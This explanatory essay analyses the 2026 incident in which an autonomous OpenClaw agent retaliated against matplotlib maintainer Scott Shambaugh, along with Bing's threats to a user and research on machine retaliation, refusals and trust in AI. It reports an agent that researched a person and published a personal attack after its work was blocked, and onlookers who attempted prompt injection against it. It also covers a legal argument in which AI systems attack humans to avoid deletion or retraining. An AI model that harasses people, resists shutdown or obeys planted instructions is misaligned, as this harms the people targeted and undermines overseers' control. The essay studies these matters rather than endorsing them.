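The agent's account on GitHub, the website where matplotlib's developers work, was ten days old when the trouble began on 10 February, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026). The agent proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent. Rathbun (2026), in *First Open Source Contribution*, describes using a script to replace all 52 uses of the function across 20 files. Matplotlib's automatic tests failed almost at once because the replacement did not work for every kind of data. The agent then limited the change to three places it had checked.

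Shambaugh closed the request, noting that the contributor was an OpenClaw agent and that the task was for humans. According to Longterm Wiki's timeline, the agent replied 30 to 40 minutes later with a post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In it, the agent drew on Shambaugh's past contributions, called the closure discrimination and speculated about his psychological motives. The agent linked to the post from the closed request and added, "Judge the code, not the coder."

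A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), reads like a work log. It lists the closure under "Obstacle encountered" and the attack under "Counterattack". A line introducing the agent's searches reads "Research the target", and one lesson is "Fight back". The agent planned to watch whether Shambaugh responded, perhaps appeal to the other maintainers, and collect future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights".

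The agent later apologised and admitted that it had breached the project's code of conduct, according to Particle.news' *Matplotlib Maintainers Rebuff AI Agent, Lock Discussion After Bot's Public Attack*. Shambaugh's series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that the agent made the pull request, published the attack and apologised within 59 hours of continuous activity.

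### Discrimination or a rule about beginners

The agent was right that nobody had reviewed its code before the closure and that the decision rested on who had sent it. The maintainers only later concluded that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having, so that cannot have been the original reason. A reader called John argued to Shambaugh that a human beginner would also have been angry about the wasted time, and that rejecting the change on technical grounds would have avoided the dispute.

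The possible gain was small in absolute terms. The agent reported that the change cut the time for one operation by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 millionths of a second. A program would have to perform the operation about 134,000 times to save one second.

Treating contributors differently is prejudice only if the difference between them is irrelevant to the decision, and the maintainers had two reasons to think it was relevant. First, their policy already required a human who could show that they understood any new code. Second, volunteers have to check every proposal, and an agent can produce changes much faster than a volunteer can read them. The volunteers were facing what PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* calls a tidal wave of AI-generated code.

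The other reason was that the maintainers had set this task aside to help new programmers join the project. Shambaugh had found the speed-up, described the solution and measured the gain himself, which he says took longer than making the change would have. The task was meant to give a beginner practice, so even a correct solution from an agent would have defeated its purpose. Rejecting the agent's code on these grounds did not imply that the code was bad.

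Shambaugh adds that teaching is wasted on "ephemeral" agents. This is less convincing, since the agent saved notes and published the lessons of its failed first attempt. Still, notes on one agent's computer are a poor substitute for a new volunteer who might one day help with the reviewing.

The agent also accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy, because matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from him but closed the agent's 36% one. Shambaugh had found the second improvement too, so the comparison is weak evidence of whose work was better.

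### The charge of insecurity

In *Two Hours of War*, the agent attributes the closure to "ego and insecurity" and describes maintainers who block good code because they feel threatened by AI. This explanation relies on status threat, and experiments have found that people can feel outranked by a machine that beats them. But the agent had read Shambaugh's record of contributions and a short message closing a request, and neither was evidence that he felt this way.

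Most of what is known about Shambaugh's behaviour counts against the claim that he rejected the code because he felt threatened by AI. He had left an easy improvement for somebody else when he could have taken the credit. He also writes that he had been experimenting with Claude Code on his own computer. And matplotlib's policy allows people to contribute code written with AI if they understand it, a rule that maintainers would be unlikely to adopt if they could not bear to see a machine do their work.

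None of this proves that he felt no rivalry. A better test would be how maintainers treat the same AI-written code when a human submits it and can explain it. If they still rejected it more often than code written by hand, the agent's theory would look more plausible.

Whether the attack was retaliation in the strict sense also depends on whether the closure was fair. Retaliation is a response to mistreatment, such as unfair exclusion, and enforcing a reasonable rule is not mistreatment. If the maintainers' reasons were good, the agent responded with hostility to a legitimate refusal and described its response as fighting back.

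### What the operator disclosed

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, check GitHub for mentions of itself, and run this routine through scheduled reminders.

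Two instructions look especially important. One was to blog frequently and document its dealings on GitHub, so the agent would probably have written about the closure anyway, as it had about the failed tests. The other was the operator's usual answer when the agent reported a comment, which Shambaugh quotes as "you respond, dont ask me". This removed a person's chance to read the attack and stop it.

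The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One sentence of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the denials before and after it suggest that the word "not" is missing. The operator says that when the agent reported the bad reception, they replied only "you should act more professional". The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

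The operator also published SOUL.md, a file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you. Push back when necessary." But it also called for "charm over cruelty", and its "only real rule" began with an instruction not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with no trace of a jailbreak.

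It is unclear who wrote the combative parts. OpenClaw's standard file invites the agent to edit it, and the operator could not say when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared. Spelling mistakes elsewhere in the file suggest that a person wrote at least some of it. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely supplied several lines and the agent added or changed others.

### The case that a human shaped the attack

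Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

The last possibility is the easiest to doubt, because the account was active at regular intervals day and night for 59 hours, and the agent researched and wrote its long posts faster than a person could by hand. jmason had also heard the theory that a human was pretending, but found it hard to reconcile with the large number of posts and their machine-like style.

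But this evidence does little to rule out that the operator ordered the attack. The operator could have typed one angry sentence in the half hour after the closure and left the agent to do the rest, and the activity record and the prose would look the same either way. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), argued that nobody can know the agent acted autonomously without seeing the prompt, and that an AI can no more bear responsibility than a typewriter can. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* also leaves the question open, with the word "allegedly" in its title.

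Readers of Shambaugh's blog raised other objections. Évelyne thought the attack differed too much in tone from the agent's other posts, and suggested that the operator had been role-playing through the agent and took the rejection personally. Shambaugh had said that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such attacks when used through their websites. Another reader replied that an operator who wanted one would have asked for an emotional response to discrimination, not a hit piece.

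Moltbook, the social network for agents, gives some reason to suspect human involvement. People had set up agents with personalities and let them post there, and in many of the posts the machines seemed to be developing their own society. Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University that estimated that 54% of the activity came from humans posing as bots. It was unclear how much of this came from people prompting their agents and how much from people writing the posts themselves.

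Suppose a sceptic starts with that figure and assumes a 54% chance that a human was behind the attack. Shambaugh's odds for the two human explanations add up to 25%. To bring the sceptic down to that level, the evidence would have to be about 3.5 times as likely if the agent acted alone as if a human was behind it:

(0.54 ÷ 0.46) ÷ (0.25 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 3.5

Some evidence favours the agent acting alone. It apologised and made no further personal attacks, which would be strange if the operator was a troll, and a guilty operator could have stayed silent. But the operator is anonymous, had an obvious reason to play down their role and released no private logs, so the published SOUL.md could be an invention. Moltbook may also be a poor starting point, because people went there to make their bots look dramatic. Shambaugh's 75% is a reasonable guess, but the sceptics' version remains a serious possibility.

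### Persona, imitation and a blocked task

If the agent did act alone, its instructions were probably the main cause of the attack. A character that regards itself as a god of programming and must not back down when it is right will find it hard to accept a polite refusal. One could test this by giving the same model the same closed request without the combative instructions, but this would be hard to do exactly because the operator had switched between models from several companies.

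Imitation would also explain the attack well. People have written many angry posts about having their work rejected, and many arguments against judging people by what they are. Shambaugh gave the cue for both by closing the request and citing the contributor's identity as the reason. SOUL.md did not mention discrimination or gatekeeping, so the agent probably took those themes from its training data or from what it had read online.

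The agent attacked Shambaugh after he blocked its task, and in its log it treated him as an obstacle. He had not insulted the agent, so it was not matching his tone. But being blocked does not by itself explain such a personal attack. The agent kept submitting code to other projects without attacking anyone else, although by then its operator had also advised it to be more professional.

The agent's posts are full of indignation, but like any transcript they cannot show whether it felt a grievance.

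### Bing's threats and an agent that gave way

Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened people by name three years earlier. Microsoft added it to the search engine in February 2023, and users soon found ways to make it reveal its confidential instructions. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, posted them on Twitter. When he later asked the chatbot what it thought of him, it searched for him online, found what he had done and called him a threat to its security. It told him it would not harm him "unless you harm me first". Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns, after finding that long ones could confuse the model.

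Nobody at Microsoft wanted its search engine to threaten customers, so the episode makes it easier to believe that Rathbun attacked Shambaugh without an order. But Bing had a clearer provocation, because von Hagen had published rules it was instructed to keep confidential, whereas Shambaugh was enforcing a rule. Bing also couldn't carry out its threats, because it could only search the web and reply to the user, while Rathbun could publish on its blog.

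An agent can also respond to pressure by giving in rather than attacking. *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) describes tests of agents with real tools and memory, one of which made concessions when a person kept blaming it. This response is also risky, since someone with bad intentions could use blame to make an agent do harmful things.

The two cases differ in too many ways to show why one agent attacked and the other yielded. One possible reason is that people tend to apologize when blamed and argue when refused, and human writing contains many examples of each. Rathbun itself became much more conciliatory once it was criticized. It may have apologized in response to the outcry or in obedience to its operator's remark about acting professionally.

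### How people took sides

Most people who reacted on GitHub disapproved of the attack. Longterm Wiki reports that the agent's comment linking to the attack received 7 thumbs up, 245 thumbs down and 59 laughing faces.

The agent got more support elsewhere. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet sided with it, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. He thinks the agent's post persuaded people because it was emotionally compelling and checking every claim takes too much work. But people who shared the blog may already have sympathised with the agent, and some commenters may have agreed that code should be judged on its merits without approving of the attack.

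A few readers thought the agent had been wronged. One commenter, John, called such agents victims, and another told Shambaugh that the AI would not have said anything bad about him if he had been nicer to it.

Other people tried to sabotage the agent. Kim Bruning, a reader of Shambaugh's blog, reported that many people had filled the agent's pages with a sequence of characters that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. There were also many attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions. "Frankly it's the humans who are scaring me most here", Bruning wrote. The sabotage is the clearest sign of escalation in the affair, but it came from onlookers rather than from the man the agent had attacked.

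Shambaugh replied patiently on GitHub, explaining the policy, offering the agent grace and asking for the same in return. He was much more alarmed on his blog, where he wrote that "the appropriate emotional response is terror". He worried that a future employer might ask ChatGPT to review his application, and that it would find the agent's post and report that he was prejudiced. The agent had accused him of fearing for his ego, but he described a realistic threat to his reputation and job prospects.

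Part of that fear soon came true. The technology site Ars Technica published an article about the incident that included quotations Shambaugh had never written, and then admitted that an AI tool had made them up. The site withdrew the article and its reporter apologised.

Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing his own version of events, so that anyone searching for his name would find it. He later published the agent's activity data, asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account as a public record. The account then became inactive. He also called for rules that would identify AI agents, make them traceable to their owners and hold operators liable for what their agents do.

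Matplotlib closed the agent's submission under an existing policy, so it needed no new rule to keep the agent out. Its maintainers stood by the decision and locked the discussion. The case made other volunteer-run groups think about their own rules. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* raises the question of what would happen if agents began writing for the magazine or taking part in actuaries' professional exams, which volunteers also run. One of Shambaugh's readers suggested charging agents $100 in bitcoin for each code change they submit, to make their operators more careful. Another wondered whether a determined enough agent would extort the money from a stranger.

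## How people react when a machine answers back

People's reactions to a machine's reply are hard to study in a laboratory, because participants tend to behave well there and ethics boards may object to asking them to abuse a robot. Some researchers therefore show participants a conflict between a machine and someone else and ask what they think of it.

### A robot that hits back

In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) used a spoof video by the special-effects company Corridor Digital. In it, people bully a humanoid robot, kicking it and eventually shooting at it, until it turns on them. The company had filmed a human actor in the robot's role and then covered the actor with a computer-generated robot, so the researchers had two versions of the same events, one with a human victim and one with a robot.

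The analysis covers 127 people, each of whom saw only one version. They watched 14 clips of abuse and then two clips in which the victim fought back, first by tearing a hockey stick from a bully's hands and later by hitting and kicking. They rated how acceptable the behaviour in each clip was, from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("required"):

| Behaviour | Human victim | Robot victim |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing the victim | 2.40 | 2.53 |
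| The victim fighting back | 3.74 | 2.99 |

Viewers condemned the abuse of the robot about as strongly as the abuse of the human, but they were significantly less willing to accept the robot's retaliation than the human's, a medium-sized difference (d of about 0.54). On the rating scale, 3 meant "frowned upon" and 4 meant "discretionary". Viewers rated the human's retaliation as close to discretionary and the robot's as frowned upon, even though they had just watched people abuse the robot 14 times.

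Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that people may think robots deserve protection from harm but have no right to defend themselves. They compare this to the common view that people may own and even kill animals but not mistreat them. They also cite an earlier study in which just over half of 15-year-olds thought it was wrong to lock a protesting robot in a closet, but fewer than one in ten objected to owning and selling it.

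Other explanations don't involve rights. People may expect a robot to stay rational when a human would lose their temper, or the robot may remind them of films about machine uprisings. Viewers may also have thought a kick from a metal machine would do more damage. Viewers rated the robot's retaliation as more abusive than the human's, and this statistically accounted for the whole difference in acceptability. But calling an act abusive is close to calling it unacceptable, so the analysis doesn't explain much about why they found the robot's retaliation less acceptable.

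The equal ratings for the abuse itself may be misleading. Nobody rated both victims, so people may have used a milder standard for the robot and meant something less serious by "unacceptable" than they did for a human.

*Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store*, published by Tom's Guide on 2 September 2026, describes an apparent case of a robot retaliating. Its subheading raises the possibility that the incident is an advertisement or "AI slop", meaning cheap AI-generated content. It is unclear whether the event happened and, if it did, what the robot was doing or whether someone was controlling it. According to Bartneck and Keijsers, Corridor Digital's spoof fooled nearly everyone, so a convincing clip is weak evidence. Even in genuine footage, a robot that steps forward or swings its arms after a push may only be keeping its balance.

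### What users feel after a counterattack

In *Empathy Is All You Need*, Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020) assigned 98 participants to insult, threaten or swear at three voice assistants in turn. One assistant avoided the subject, one replied with empathy and one counterattacked. After each conversation, participants rated their anger, guilt and shame, because guilt and shame tend to make people less aggressive.

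Participants felt less angry and more guilty with the empathetic assistant than with the other two, and they judged it the most capable. They rated the avoiding assistant the least appropriate and least competent. Their opinions of the counterattacking assistant were mixed.

A counterattack therefore seems to be a worse way to calm someone down than empathy. But empathy also did better than changing the subject, so the result doesn't show that counterattacks make people angrier than they would otherwise be. The participants also insulted the assistant because a researcher asked them to. Someone in that position has little anger to lose, and may feel guilty more easily than someone who meant the insult.

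Observers' judgements broadly agree with these findings. Cercas Curry and Rieser asked crowd workers to rate how appropriate various replies to abuse were, and polite refusals consistently scored well. Ratings of some other replies depended on the rater's age and the severity of the abuse.

### What Alexa users did next

Li, Soylu and Manning (2021), in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, measured what abusive users did after a reply. They ran a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa devices for three months in 2020 and collected 13,276 conversations in which users said something offensive. The chatbot picked a type of reply for each conversation, and the researchers counted how often the user was offensive again:

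| Reply | Conversations | Offensive again |
|---|---|---|
| Asks why the user said it | 1,755 | 95.2% |
| Avoids the subject | 1,724 | 91.8% |
| Objects, then offers a new topic | 1,859 | 47.1% |
| Avoids the subject, then offers a new topic | 1,759 | 46.6% |
| Empathises, then offers a new topic | 1,814 | 43.2% |
| Avoids the subject, uses the user's name, then offers a new topic | 860 | 40.6% |

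Offering a new topic, such as the user's favourite musician, roughly halved the rate. Asking for a reason seems to have encouraged users to repeat the offence. The low figure in the last row comes only from users who had volunteered a name, who may have been friendlier to begin with. Using the name without a new topic did not help.

The new topic may have worked by giving users something else to say, without making them less hostile. After avoidance alone, users who offended again did so almost immediately, and the rest usually ended the conversation. With a new topic, users who offended again took about seven turns.

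The third row is the experiment's closest test of whether answering back provokes people. The share of users who offended again was 0.5 percentage points higher when the chatbot objected than when it avoided the subject. Given the sample sizes, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points lower to 4 points higher, so a calm objection had no large effect in either direction.

The objection was very mild, though. In the researchers' example, the chatbot calls a remark "a very suggestive thing to say", says they shouldn't be talking about it and moves on. That sets a boundary, but a chatbot that returned an insult might get a different reaction. The chatbot was part of a competition that required the researchers to keep customers satisfied, which ruled out some other kinds of reply. More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual, so the results may not apply to people who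 are furious about a wrong answer.

Empathy reduced repeat offences by 3.5 points compared with avoidance, but Li and colleagues say they need more data to confirm this because they made several comparisons. Their empathetic reply included an apology, "Sorry to disappoint", but they tested it only together with a new topic, so it is unclear whether it would calm people on its own.

In a more recent experiment with 394 people, an empathetic version of a banking voice assistant reduced verbal aggression when the assistant failed at its task.

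Li and colleagues warn that when an assistant with a female voice politely ignores sexual remarks, it may reinforce the idea that women should put up with them, even if this calms the user. The objection worked about as well as avoidance, so a company could have its assistant object without expecting much more abuse.

### Refusals and ended conversations

An assistant that stops helping an abusive user takes something away from them, even if it is polite. There is more research on how people react when an assistant refuses a request than when it refuses to put up with insults.

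*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reviews research on how people react to refusals. Wester and colleagues found in 2024 that people often saw brief denials as more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or redirected them. Zheng and colleagues found in 2025 that people disliked unexplained refusals more than answers that gave safe general information and left out the harmful details. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that users preferred full compliance even to a refusal with an explanation.

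*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* suggests that an occasional refusal may look like proper caution, while repeated refusals may make a system look incapable. If so, an assistant that refuses too often could lose status even if it is never rude. People who dislike being left without an answer may react worst.

People who turn to a chatbot for emotional support may take a refusal more personally. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 people. The professionals rated refusals as somewhat more helpful than the users did (4.07 against 3.64). Both groups rated the long-term psychological effects of refusals more favourably than the short-term ones (4.07 against 3.49). Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced such a refusal, so these ratings are partly guesses about how it would feel.

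People can also see a refusal as a malfunction. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 AI non-experts and showed them invented chats. In one, the AI told someone who wanted a confidence boost that others might find them exhausting. In another, it locked a worker out of leisure activities for 48 hours and threatened further restrictions if the worker tried to override it.

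For every kind of behaviour, some interviewees objected that the AI was not doing its job or that it was socially out of line. Which objection people have could affect whether a quarrel escalates. Someone who thinks a rude chatbot is broken may just close the window, while someone who thinks it meant the insult has more reason to insult it back. Banks also notes that people sometimes interpret a missing response as a refusal, so a technical fault can look like defiance.

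These findings may not apply to users whom an assistant cuts off for abuse. Someone who has typed five insults probably knows why the assistant ended the conversation, whereas someone refused an answer to a reasonable question can feel wronged. The abuse experiment by Guey and colleagues used prewritten user messages, so it could not measure how people react. Refusals do not appear to be the main trigger of abuse in Searchable's data, but we can't tell how likely each refusal was to provoke abuse without knowing how often assistants refused.

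Experimenters could test this by letting real users continue after an assistant objects, pauses or ends the chat. They would also have to follow users into their next conversation, because ending a chat will always appear to stop the abuse in that chat.

### Robots that shut down and people who step in

A machine's reply can also affect bystanders. Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*, put 48 participants in a room with Cozmo, a small toy robot, and a man posing as another participant. The man did badly at a memory task and took it out on Cozmo, calling it a "stupid toy" and worse, then shaking it and knocking it over.

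Cozmo ignored the abuse, looked sad and shut down for 15 seconds, or reacted emotionally, showing sadness at first and anger later. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the verbal mistreatment at 6.63 when the robot shut down, 5.13 when it reacted emotionally and 5.06 when it ignored the abuse. The shutdown also distressed them more than the emotional reaction did (5.71 against 4.46).

Of the 48 participants, 45 helped the robot by setting it upright, though seven of them waited until the man had left the room. More than half made some discouraging comment, but nobody told him outright to stop. The robot's reaction had no detectable effect on how many people helped, which is unsurprising because almost everyone did.

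Tan and colleagues suggest that the angry robot may have looked able to defend itself. Some participants also found its noises annoying. Among those who said they had intervened, half of the ten people in the shutdown group said they had felt bad for the robot, but none of the eight in the emotional group did. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the disapproval of the robot that hit back in the spoof video. People may feel less sorry for a helpless machine once it acts angry.

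Participants had other reasons for helping besides sympathy. Some wanted the robot to work, some wanted a tidy table, and one said they didn't have "robot repair money". Several of those who said they had not intervened felt that how a stranger treats an object is the stranger's own business.

IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* describes a follow-up study at Yale University by Connolly, Vázquez and colleagues. Each of 30 participants built structures from wooden blocks with three Cozmo robots and a fake participant. Whenever one robot made a mistake, the fake participant abused it, eventually throwing it across the table. The robot looked sad and shut down for ten seconds. In one condition, the other two robots ignored this; in the second, they turned toward the abused robot and looked sad.

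Participants were more likely to intervene when the other robots looked sad. Yet they did not report more empathy for the victim or see its treatment as more abusive. The researchers offer conformity as one explanation. When the other robots ignored the abuse, people may have taken this as a sign that they should ignore it too.

A remark by the fake participant may be a simpler explanation. When the robots looked sad, the fake participant said that they "looked sad for him", admitting that something was wrong, which may have made it easier to object. The experiment can't separate the effect of the robots from the effect of the remark.

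In an early trial, the robot wrecked a structure that the people had built. One participant saw the fake participant mistreat the robot and then mildly mistreated a robot too. Vázquez told IEEE Spectrum that people may turn against a robot if its mistakes are bad enough. Bystanders can therefore join in the mistreatment as well as help the robot, and the robot's competence may influence which they do.

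A robot's signs of suffering also affect the person mistreating it. According to heise's *Study: Can humans feel compassion for robots?*, Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University asked people to shake a robot and found that they felt guiltier when it seemed to be in pain. Vázquez recommends that a mistreated robot express sadness and shut down briefly. This is the physical equivalent of soft disengagement, and it might protect delivery robots better than anger would. But a company that makes a robot whimper is manipulating people, because as far as anyone knows, the robot feels no pain.

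### One AI's misconduct and the reputation of all AIs

People who see a machine behave badly may think less of other machines too, an effect psychologists call moral spillover. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether this effect is stronger for AI than for humans.

Participants read about an assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its colleagues' work and got many of them into trouble. In the other, it followed standard procedure and downloaded ordinary software. Some participants read that the assistant was human and others that it was an AI.

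In the first experiment, 720 people rated both the individual assistant and assistants of the same kind in general. The misconduct damaged the reputation of both chatbot and human assistants. On a seven-point scale, the perceived tendency to act immorally rose from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. The rise was not significantly larger for chatbots.

The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about AIs and humans in general. This time only the AI's misconduct spread:

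| Rating of the whole group | After ordinary behaviour | After misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| AIs' tendency to act immorally | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans' tendency to act immorally | 4.05 | 4.15 |
| Moral concern that AIs deserve | 4.28 | 3.65 |
| Moral concern that humans deserve | 6.59 | 6.34 |

Neither change for humans was statistically significant. The drop in moral concern for AIs matters most here, because the scale measured, among other things, whether people agreed that AIs deserve respect. One assistant's misconduct made people less inclined to think that uninvolved AIs deserved decent treatment.

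After misconduct, people's ratings of how much moral concern Ezal deserved fell by 1.69 points when Ezal was human and by 1.25 points when Ezal was an AI. People blamed the human as an individual, while some of the AI's bad reputation spread to AIs in general.

"Double standard" is a slightly misleading name for this. AIs' reputation changed more than humans' did, but even after the misconduct, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general. People also know thousands of humans, good and bad, so they learn little from one more bad one. They have seen far fewer AIs misbehave and may reasonably learn more from each case.

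Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as an outgroup whose members are all alike. They did not test this explanation, and their second experiment changed three things at once: it gave the assistant a different name, changed the breadth of the group and had participants rate both humans and AIs. The explanation does fit earlier experiments by Longoni and colleagues on government welfare programmes, which Manoli and colleagues cite. In those experiments, people generalised from one algorithm's error to other algorithms more than from one person's error to other people, partly because they saw algorithms as more alike.

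Someone who distrusts two chatbots after one misbehaves has a good reason if both run on the same model, because they share whatever tendencies its training produced. The reason is much weaker if the other chatbot runs on a different company's model, and weaker still if the other machine is a delivery robot.

### How a single quarrel could spread

Spillover could carry a conflict to people and machines that had no part in it. Suppose an agent publishes an attack on a programmer, and a reader decides that AI agents are malicious and is rude to a customer-service chatbot the next day. If that chatbot answers with an insult and the reader posts it online, a new audience sees an AI behaving badly.

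Whether such a conflict grows depends on how many new public incidents each one causes:

new incidents = people who hear of it × share who mistreat another AI because of it × share of those cases in which the AI retaliates publicly

In a made-up example, if 10,000 people hear of an incident, 1% of them mistreat another AI, and one in 1,000 of those AIs retaliates publicly, the incident leads to an average of 0.1 new ones, so the conflict dies out. If a million people hear of it, it leads to 10, but most of those would reach far fewer people.

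Some steps have better evidence than others. Manoli and colleagues showed that opinions of other AIs fall, but they measured this straight after people read a story, and did not test whether it lasts or changes how people behave. The assistant's misconduct in the story was also unprovoked. Readers may judge retaliation more leniently if they think the machine had a grievance, as some who sided with the agent in the matplotlib dispute did. The step in which machines return hostility may have the least support at present, since the models Guey and colleagues tested mostly withdrew or carried on working when users insulted them.

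One AI's good behaviour might also improve people's opinion of other AIs. Manoli and colleagues cite research in which a friendly encounter with one member of another human group improved people's opinion of that whole group, but they did not test whether a helpful AI has the same effect.

In the second experiment, the damage from Ezal's misconduct spread to AIs in general, even though Ezal had its own name. This suggests that a distinctive brand may do little to protect a company's assistant from a rival's scandal. But nobody had heard of Ezal before, and people who use two real assistants every day may be better at telling them apart.

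## The proposal to prevent conflict by giving AI systems rights

A more capable AI could do far more damage in a conflict with people than a hostile blog post does. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that today's law makes such a conflict more likely. To reduce the risk, they propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue.

The argument concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work and can carry out long-term plans. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, assume that the AI's goals partly conflict with its owner's and that it is roughly as powerful as humanity, within wide margins. People could switch off a much weaker AI and could not threaten a much stronger one. The argument does not depend on whether the AI feels anything.

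### Why each side would strike first

The law treats an AI system as its owner's property, so a company can delete or retrain it at will. If an AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company will want the replacement. Deletion would stop the AI from achieving its goals, which gives it a reason to resist. If it resisted, the police and perhaps the army would take the company's side, so the AI has a reason to disable people in general as well as its owner.

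Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack, by trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The AI's payoff comes first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma with much higher stakes than the laboratory versions.

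Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects humans to destroy it if they can.

Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it depends on three assumptions: a successful attacker gains resources the other side would have used, fighting destroys some of those resources, and attacking is better than having to defend. The last assumption is the easiest to doubt. If surprise attacks usually failed, attacking a peaceful opponent might be worth less than 3,000, and the dilemma would disappear. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

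### Why protection from mistreatment is not enough

An obvious remedy is to ban the worst treatment, such as deleting an AI needlessly or changing its goals without its consent. Owners could still make it work for them all the time. In this version of the game, humans choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it:

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
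| AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans do at least as well by exploiting the AI whatever it does, and an exploited AI does better by obeying than by attacking. The result is peace, but only with certain payoffs. The ban moves 1,500 from humans to the AI. The AI must end up with more than 1,000 or it will rebel, and humans must keep more than 3,000 or they will prefer to leave the AI alone, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to share. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no ban could keep the peace, though the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

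Under the ban, people would also be less safe if they became kinder to AIs. The AI obeys only while humans exploit it, because an AI that humans leave alone can get 5,000 by attacking.

A more serious problem is that the AI has reason to expect its owners to withdraw protection eventually, because it costs them money. They would be especially tempted to do so if they thought the AI would soon be too strong to control.

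None of this makes a ban on cruelty pointless. If AI systems can suffer, protecting them matters whether or not it prevents a war.

### What contracts change

Suppose an AI offers a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. If both sides keep the bargain, each gets 3. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. If neither delivers, both get 1. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so without a way to enforce the deal, neither side will deliver.

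A court can change these payoffs. If the victim can sue, the cheater has to pay damages and both sides get 2 after legal costs, so honesty now earns more than cheating.

A contract not to start a war would be worthless, since the winner could destroy the courts. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on a long series of ordinary deals between humans and AI systems. Each deal is worth only 3 to each side, but an attack would end the series. After 1,667 deals, each side would have earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

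The AI also needs property rights, or its owner could take whatever it earned. It needs the right to sue people who harm it, because otherwise they could threaten it into accepting bad terms. Corporations already have these rights, though they aren't human and their goals often conflict with people's.

There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between human groups. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But AI systems might be able to copy themselves and expect to do all of humans' work, which neither group in these studies could do.

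The calculation also ignores the possibility that trade might end for some other reason. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for discounting, which gives less weight to later gains, would generally just mean more deals. That is true only if the discount is small. If the chance of another deal after each one is w, the expected value of trading is:

3 ÷ (1 − w)

This exceeds 5,000 only if w is above 0.9994, so trade is worth less than an attack if each deal has more than a 0.06% chance of being the last. An economy with billions of small deals could easily meet this condition, but if there were only a handful of deals a year, each would have to be worth much more than 3.

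### How much trust peace requires

Even when trade is worth more than conquest, attacking is still the best response to an opponent who is about to attack. Salib and Goldstein point out that the game has become a stag hunt, in which each side wants peace as long as the other does too.

Their payoffs show how much trust this takes. Suppose peaceful trade is worth V in total, and p is the chance that the other side is peaceful. A side that trades expects p × V, because it gets nothing if the other side attacks. A side that attacks expects 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Trading is better if:

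p > 1,000 ÷ (V − 4,000)

When V is 5,001, each side must be at least 99.9% sure that the other will keep the peace. The required confidence falls to 50% when V is 6,000 and to about 17% when V is 10,000. Peace therefore becomes possible at the 1,667th deal, but nervous opponents would need to expect much more from trade before they could rely on it.

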